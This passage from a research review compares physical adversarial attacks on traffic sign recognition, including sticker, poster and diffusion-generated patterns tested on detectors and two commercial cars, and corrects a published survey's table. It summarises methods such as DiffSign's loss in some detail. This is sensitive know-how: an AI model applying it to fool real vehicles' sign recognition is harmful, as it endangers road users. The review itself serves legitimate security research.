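Wang and colleagues suggest that spatial memorization may be a major reason for the low success rate on commercial cars. They cite a test of the hiding attacks on six other research detectors. The attacks succeeded in 39.1% of frames on average, but SysHA was 12.6%, much closer to the 6.67% on the cars.

The results on the individual cars don't fit this explanation well. C1 had no such memory, so it should have been the easiest to fool, but it displayed the stop sign in all 18 attack runs. C2 had the memory, yet it was the only car that any attack fooled.

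This doesn't rule out memorization as a cause on the other cars. The rule for stop signs was also strict for C1, since an attack counted as failed if the sign appeared on the display even once before the car passed it. One car is also a small sample, and the stickers may not have transferred to its network.

The display looks the same whether the stickers never fooled the network or fooled it in most frames until one detection entered the memory, so it can't show which happened. The researchers could distinguish the two cases by running their memory test with altered signs. They could show a sign to a parked car for a second at each distance, clear the memory in between, and see at which distances the car detects it.

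The low test speed also makes hiding attacks harder. At 5 mph, a car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres, compared with about two seconds at 35 mph, so it has many more chances to detect the sign. If a hiding attack succeeds in 90% of one-second segments, SysHA over those 30 metres is about 24% at 5 mph and 82% at 35 mph. The tests may therefore underestimate hiding attacks at normal speeds. The two successes are also more impressive because the stickers had to hide the sign from C2 throughout a slow approach.

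### A false sign that worked on two cars

Nine months after the 2025 conference, a team that included two of the same researchers reported a 97% success rate on commercial cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DiffSign, an appearing attack. It produces pictures, such as a ghost or a panda, that look like street art or advertisements but that a detector classifies as a chosen traffic sign.

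DiffSign uses Stable Diffusion, a program that turns a written description into a picture by removing noise step by step. The attacker describes a stop sign but replaces the word "STOP" with something like ghost paint. The program then adjusts its starting noise to minimise

$$L_s+\lambda L_d$$

The detection term $L_d$ is high when YOLOv5's confidence in the target sign is below the detection threshold. The similarity term $L_s$ uses CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a text, to keep the picture close to the ghost and away from an ordinary stop sign. For Chinese speed limit signs, which Stable Diffusion draws badly, the program starts from a picture of the real sign. In digital tests, this change raised the success rate from 14.6% to 82.5%.

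Ma and colleagues printed the pictures as posters 60 cm wide and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. YOLOv5 detected the target sign in 83.3% of frames overall. They then drove two cars from unnamed brands past the posters on a sunny afternoon, ten times in each scenario, with the poster either in front of the car or off to the side. One car displayed a false 5 km/h limit and the other a false "children crossing" sign. After each pass, they drove away and checked that the display had cleared, so that a sign stored from one pass wouldn't be counted again in the next.

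The two studies of commercial cars differ in almost every respect:

| | *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Hide a real sign | Make a false sign appear |
| Signs | US stop sign and 25 mph limit | 5 km/h limit and children crossing |
| Attacks | Three, published from 2018 to 2022 | One, new |
| Cars | Four | Two |
| Runs | 3 per combination, 90 in all | 10 per scenario, total not stated |
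| Speed | 5 mph | Not stated |
| Success | 6.67% | 97% |

The results therefore don't contradict each other. Spatial memorization predicts a difference in this direction, since a false sign needs only one detection. But this comparison doesn't establish how much of the gap memorization explains, because the attack, the signs and possibly the cars differed as well as the goal. Measuring that would require a hiding attack and an appearing attack made by the same method and tested on the same cars.

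Ma and colleagues also don't report driving the cars past an ordinary picture in the same style, one that wasn't computed to fool a detector. A car might accept some of these pictures, since the Mobileye device that Nassi and colleagues tested accepted even lottery numbers. But the computation was essential on YOLOv5, where the success rate fell to 0.9% without the detection term. In a survey of 121 participants, 21% thought that a DiffSign picture contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one.

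Ma and colleagues tested the effect on driving by putting false stop signs into a driving simulator. The car stopped for the DiffSign picture in all ten runs and never for Zhao and colleagues' false sign. According to Ma and colleagues, the detector recognised that older sign only at short range, too late to affect the car's decision. Yet the same kind of attack scores 87.6% on SysAA, which counts a detection at any distance. That is enough to display a sign on the dashboard, but a car can stop for a sign only if it detects it early enough to brake.

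## The published attacks compared side by side

The survey by Pavlitska and colleagues compares 19 attacks in a single table, mostly with ticks. Several ticks don't match the papers, and a tick can't show whether a "real-world" test used a commercial car or a print on a wall. The table below recodes the 19 attacks and adds three that the survey leaves out: *Seeing isn't Believing*, SLAP and the camera stickers of Li, Schmidt and Kolter.

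### Coding rules

The entries describe only the researchers' own work on traffic signs. They leave out later tests by other teams, as well as experiments on faces or handwritten digits.

- The baseline model is the one whose weights or answers the researchers used to compute the perturbation.
- The task is the step, detection or classification, that the attack causes to fail.
- Access is "white" if the computation used the model's weights and "queries" if it used only the model's answers. "Transfer" means that the researchers also tried the result on a model they had not used to compute it.
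- An attack is targeted if at least one version had to produce a false class chosen in advance. Appearing attacks can qualify. Hiding attacks can't, because they produce no class.
- The physical test is the most realistic one that used the attack's own perturbation. "Filmed sign" covers photographs and video of a real or printed sign, "drive-by" means video from a moving vehicle, and "commercial car" means the response of a car's own system.
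- Under code, "yes" means that the researchers or the survey announced a public release, which may no longer be online or working. "No" means that Wang and colleagues found no public code when they needed it for their 2023 study. A dash means that the survey records no release, which doesn't prove that none exists.

The years come from the survey, with one correction for Jia and colleagues. Some are the years of later published versions, so Papernot (first appeared in 2016) is listed under 2017, Yang (2020) under 2021 and Wei (2021) under 2023.

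The information in the four rows marked with a dagger comes entirely or mostly from the survey's entries. One of these rows covers *Patch-based Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2021), which uses PGD to compute a square patch.

| Year | Attack | Baseline model | Dataset | Method | Appearance | Task | Access | Targeted | Physical test | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
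| 2017 | RP2, Eykholt and colleagues | LISA-CNN, GTSRB-CNN | LISA, GTSRB | RP2 | Stickers or poster | Classification | White | Yes | Drive-by | Partly |
| 2017 | Papernot and colleagues | Own network | GTSRB | Substitute training, FGSM | Change to whole image | Classification | Queries (labels) | No | None | – |
| 2017 | Lu and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | COCO, own videos | Many small gradient steps | Altered sign | Detection | White, transfer | No | Drive-by | – |
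| 2018 | *Rogue Signs*, Sitawarin and colleagues | Multi-scale network | GTSRB | Carlini and Wagner's loss with EOT | Logos, custom signs | Classification | White | Yes | Drive-by | Yes |
| 2018 | DARTS, Sitawarin and colleagues | Multi-scale network | GTSRB, GTSDB | As above, plus lenticular print | Logos, custom signs, two-picture signs | Classification | White, transfer | Yes | Drive-by | Yes |
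| 2018 | ShapeShifter, Chen and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | COCO | EOT over proposed regions | Altered red area of sign | Detection | White, transfer | Yes | Drive-by | Yes |
| 2018 | RP2 for detectors, Eykholt and colleagues | YOLOv2 | COCO | RP2 with new loss | Stickers, poster, patch | Detection | White, transfer | Appearing attack only | Filmed sign | No |
| 2018 | *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao and colleagues (added) | YOLOv3 | COCO | Feature term, nested patterns | Stickers, poster | Detection | White, transfer | Appearing attack only | Filmed sign | No |
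| 2019 | PS-GAN, Liu and colleagues | Multi-scale network, VGG16, ResNet-34 | GTSRB, ImageNet | GAN with attention map | Scrawls | Classification | White, transfer | No | Filmed sign | – |
| 2019 | Morgulis and colleagues | Multi-scale network, DenseNet | GTSRB | EOT with new views at each step | Grey shading | Classification | White, transfer | Yes | Commercial car | – |
| 2019 | Camera stickers, Li and colleagues (added) | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Search over dot positions and colours | Dots on the lens | Classification | White | Yes | Filmed sign | – |
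| 2020 | SLAP, Lovisotto and colleagues (added) | YOLOv3, Mask R-CNN, LISA-CNN, GTSRB-CNN | COCO, LISA, GTSRB | EOT with measured colours | Projected light | Both | White, transfer | No | Drive-by | – |
| 2021 | Adaptive square attack, Li and colleagues† | CNN-STN | GTSRB | Random squares | Altered image | Classification | Queries (scores) | Yes | None | – |
| 2021 | Yang and colleagues | Three-layer network | LISA, GTSRB | RP2 with soft attention map | Shadow-like spots | Classification | White | Yes | Filmed sign | Yes |
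| 2021 | Woitschek and Schneider | CNN-STN | GTSRB | SPSA, model stealing | Altered sign | Classification | Queries (scores or labels) | Yes | None (simulated views) | – |
| 2021 | Ye and colleagues† | VGG16, ResNet-34, GoogLeNet, ensemble | GTSRB | PGD | Square patch | Classification | White | No | Kind not given | – |
| 2021 | *The Translucent Patch*, Zolfi and colleagues | YOLOv5 | LISA, Mapillary, BDD | Gradient search over ovals | Film on the lens | Detection | White | No | Filmed screen | – |
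| 2022 | Zhong and colleagues | LISA-CNN, GTSRB-CNN | LISA, GTSRB | Particle swarm with EOT | Shadow | Classification | Queries (scores) | No | Filmed sign | Yes |
| 2022 | Jia and colleagues | YOLOv5 | TT100K | EOT with one loss per effect | Altered sign | Both | White, transfer | Two of four signs | Commercial car | No |
| 2023 | Public-attention attack, Chi and colleagues† | MCDNN, CNN-STN | GTSRB | Attention-based | Altered sign | Classification | Black-box, kind not given | No | None | – |
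| 2023 | Raindrops, Liu and colleagues | ResNet18 | GTSRB, TT100K | GAN | Water drops | Classification | White, or random tries | No | None | – |
| 2023 | *Adversarial Sticker*, Wei, Guo and Yu† | YOLOv1 | TT100K | Search over sticker positions | Ordinary sticker | Both | Queries (scores) | No | Kind not given | Yes |

### Where the entries depart from the survey

The survey does not mark RP2 or Yang and colleagues' "targeted attention attack" as targeted, although Eykholt and colleagues chose one target class for each sign in RP2 and mention the untargeted version only in footnotes. The YOLOv2 appearing attack gets a partial entry because its patch had to produce a stop sign. Two other attacks lose the mark because *The Translucent Patch* only hides signs and Zhong and colleagues can't choose which wrong class their shadow produces.

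The real-world mark for Papernot and colleagues has been removed because they altered only image files of traffic signs. The survey lists a second method for them, which changes a few selected pixels, but they used only FGSM on traffic signs.

The access columns are the least consistent. Pavlitska and colleagues write that most studies tested transfer to other models, yet only some of those studies have a black-box tick. ShapeShifter, the YOLOv2 attack and the December 2017 paper by Lu and colleagues all include transfer tests but have no black-box tick. The paper by Jia and colleagues has no white-box tick, although they had white-box access to YOLOv5.

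The survey lists "GAN" as the baseline model for the raindrop attack, but the GAN only generates the drops, and the attacked models were classifiers. The attack is listed as having no physical test because the experiment's real water drops fell at random. The survey also lists LISA and LISA-CNN for *Rogue Signs*, which used neither. It marks detection for DARTS but not for *Rogue Signs*, although both use the same circle search for detection and neither attacks it.

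The table here keeps YOLOv1 for Wei, Guo and Yu. The model is surprisingly old for a 2023 entry, but that doesn't make the entry wrong. The year the survey's table gives for Jia and colleagues is more clearly a mistake, because the table has 2021 and the survey's reference list has 2022.

The survey has two errors outside its table of attacks. Its text describes the YOLOv2 tests as done only in the laboratory, but Eykholt and colleagues also filmed outdoors and report lower success there. Its table of datasets dates the Mapillary sign collection to 2017 and cites *The Mapillary Vistas Dataset for Semantic Understanding of Street Scenes* (Neuhold, Ollmann and colleagues, 2017), which describes a different Mapillary collection. This mix-up probably explains the wrong year. The correct source is the 2019 paper by Ertler and colleagues.

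The corrected totals below cover only the survey's 19 attacks. An attack can count as both white-box and black-box.

| Property | Survey as printed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks classification | 16 | 15 |
| Attacks detection | 8 | 6 |
| White-box | 11 | 13 |
| Black-box | 11 | At least 14 |
| Targeted | 9 | 10 |
| Physical test | 15 | 14 |
| Test with a moving vehicle | Not recorded | 7 |
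| Public code | 7 | 7, one of them incomplete |
| Uses GTSRB | 13 | 13 |
| Uses LISA | 5 | 4 |

Five of the 19 entries changed, but the total for targeted attacks rose by only one. Seven of the 14 attacks with a physical test involved a moving vehicle, and only two of those seven involved a commercial recognition system.

### A few models, two datasets and one sign

Fourteen of the 19 attacks use GTSRB or LISA, and nine target one of the three usual classifiers or a close variant. Much of this is due to convenience. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, later researchers often used the same public implementation of the multi-scale network, written by a developer named Yadav, and Woitschek and Schneider used a public version of CNN-STN. Chen and colleagues took their detector from a public collection of trained models, so anyone could attack the same weights.

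Classifiers with the same name differ between papers because each team trained its own copy. LISA-CNN correctly classified 91% of unaltered images in the RP2 experiments but at least 99% in those of Zhong and colleagues. Two networks called "GTSRB-CNN" may also have been trained on different stop signs.

The attacks also cover a narrow range of signs. At least ten of the 22 target only or mainly stop signs, including all the attacks on detectors trained on COCO. Few other signs share a stop sign's shape and colour, whereas speed limit signs differ from each other by only a digit or two, so a result on one kind of sign is weak evidence about the other. Jia and colleagues and Morgulis and colleagues tested speed limit signs, but with different models and methods from the stop sign studies, so the table does not allow a clean comparison between the two kinds.

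None of these papers clearly shows an attacker on the road tuning a pattern by querying a real car's camera, though such attackers are common in the threat models. Seven of the 19 attacks can work without the model's weights and without relying on transfer alone, if the public-attention attack is counted. Only two of the seven have a physical test. Zhong and colleagues used no vehicle, and the survey doesn't state what kind of test Wei, Guo and Yu ran. The black-box evidence from commercial cars comes entirely from transfer.

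### Why the success rates can't be ranked

The table has no column for success rates because the papers calculate them with different denominators. Chen and colleagues filmed their "person" sign in 405 frames, and Faster R-CNN labelled it a person in 190 of them, or 47%. Sitawarin and colleagues report 95.74% for altered traffic signs, but they counted only frames in which their circle search had found the poster. Their introduction defines the rate differently, as a share of all frames.

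For ShapeShifter, the detector reported something at the altered sign in only 191 frames, and 190 of those detections were "person". By the same calculation, ShapeShifter scores 99.5% and moves ahead.

*Rogue Signs* gives no frame counts, but they can be estimated. The figure 95.74% fits 45 out of 47 frames, and the next larger sample that fits is 94. The software processed about 33 frames per approach, and there were two posters of this kind. If the car passed each poster once, the software would have processed about 66 frames, and the circle search would have found the poster in 47 of them.

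| Measure | ShapeShifter, "person" sign | *Rogue Signs*, altered traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Target class, share of frames with a detection | 99.5% (190 of 191) | 95.74% |
| Target class, share of all frames | 46.9% (190 of 405) | About 68% (estimate) |
| Any result except the correct sign, share of all frames | 99.8% (404 of 405) | Not reported |

The ranking reverses between the first two rows, and neither measure is right for both attacks. Faster R-CNN found a real stop sign beside the altered one in every frame, so the attack almost certainly caused its 214 empty results. Leaving them out hides ShapeShifter's most common effect on the detector. In *Rogue Signs*, a missed poster means that the attack failed, because the classifier never received it. Leaving out those frames overstates the attack's success.

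Other rows use still other units. RP2's stationary rate is a share of 15 camera positions, excluding any from which the classifier misread the clean sign. A year later, much the same team attacked YOLOv2 and divided by all frames, but gave no matching figure for a clean sign. Papernot and colleagues counted image files, and Morgulis and colleagues counted printed signs that fooled a car. The raindrop experiment counted an attack as successful if it produced one wrong frame in five seconds. Studies that count frames can also use different confidence thresholds for a detection, such as 10% for YOLOv2 and 30% for ShapeShifter.

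Researchers could avoid much of this by publishing how many times the model returned the correct class, the target class, another class or nothing, for both the altered and the clean sign. Chen and colleagues came close to doing this, so their result can be recalculated.

### Code and repeated experiments

Since the published rates can't be ranked, a fair comparison requires running the attacks again on the same model. Seven of the 19 attacks have a recorded public release, but a release may omit part of the method. RP2, for example, finds positions for its stickers before computing their colours. According to *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024), the code for finding those positions is not public.

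That paper therefore used the fixed positions that Eykholt and colleagues had published for stop signs. It also tested a variant of RP2 that places several stickers, and the four-sticker version was the strongest physical-style attack in its evaluation, though all these tests were digital. Part of that lead over the original RP2 may come from the missing placement step, since positions chosen for one network may not suit another.

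Missing details have caused disputes before. When Chen and colleagues presented ShapeShifter as the first reproducible targeted attack on Faster R-CNN, they complained that the RP2 team had announced stickers that fooled YOLO without revealing how it made them. The team published its method three months later, but Wang and colleagues found no public code for it in 2023. They also had to rebuild the attack by Jia and colleagues, and the two studies got very different results with it at close range.

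Complete code isn't enough to reproduce a printed object. Chen and colleagues used two printers to save time, since one sign could take more than half an hour to print. They printed the strong patterns on a photo printer and the faint ones on a different machine. The faint patterns did much worse, as expected, but part of the difference may be due to the change of printer, so repeating the experiment with one printer could show a smaller gap.

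The two attacks tested on commercial cars are among the hardest to repeat because neither has a recorded code release and the cars' networks are secret.
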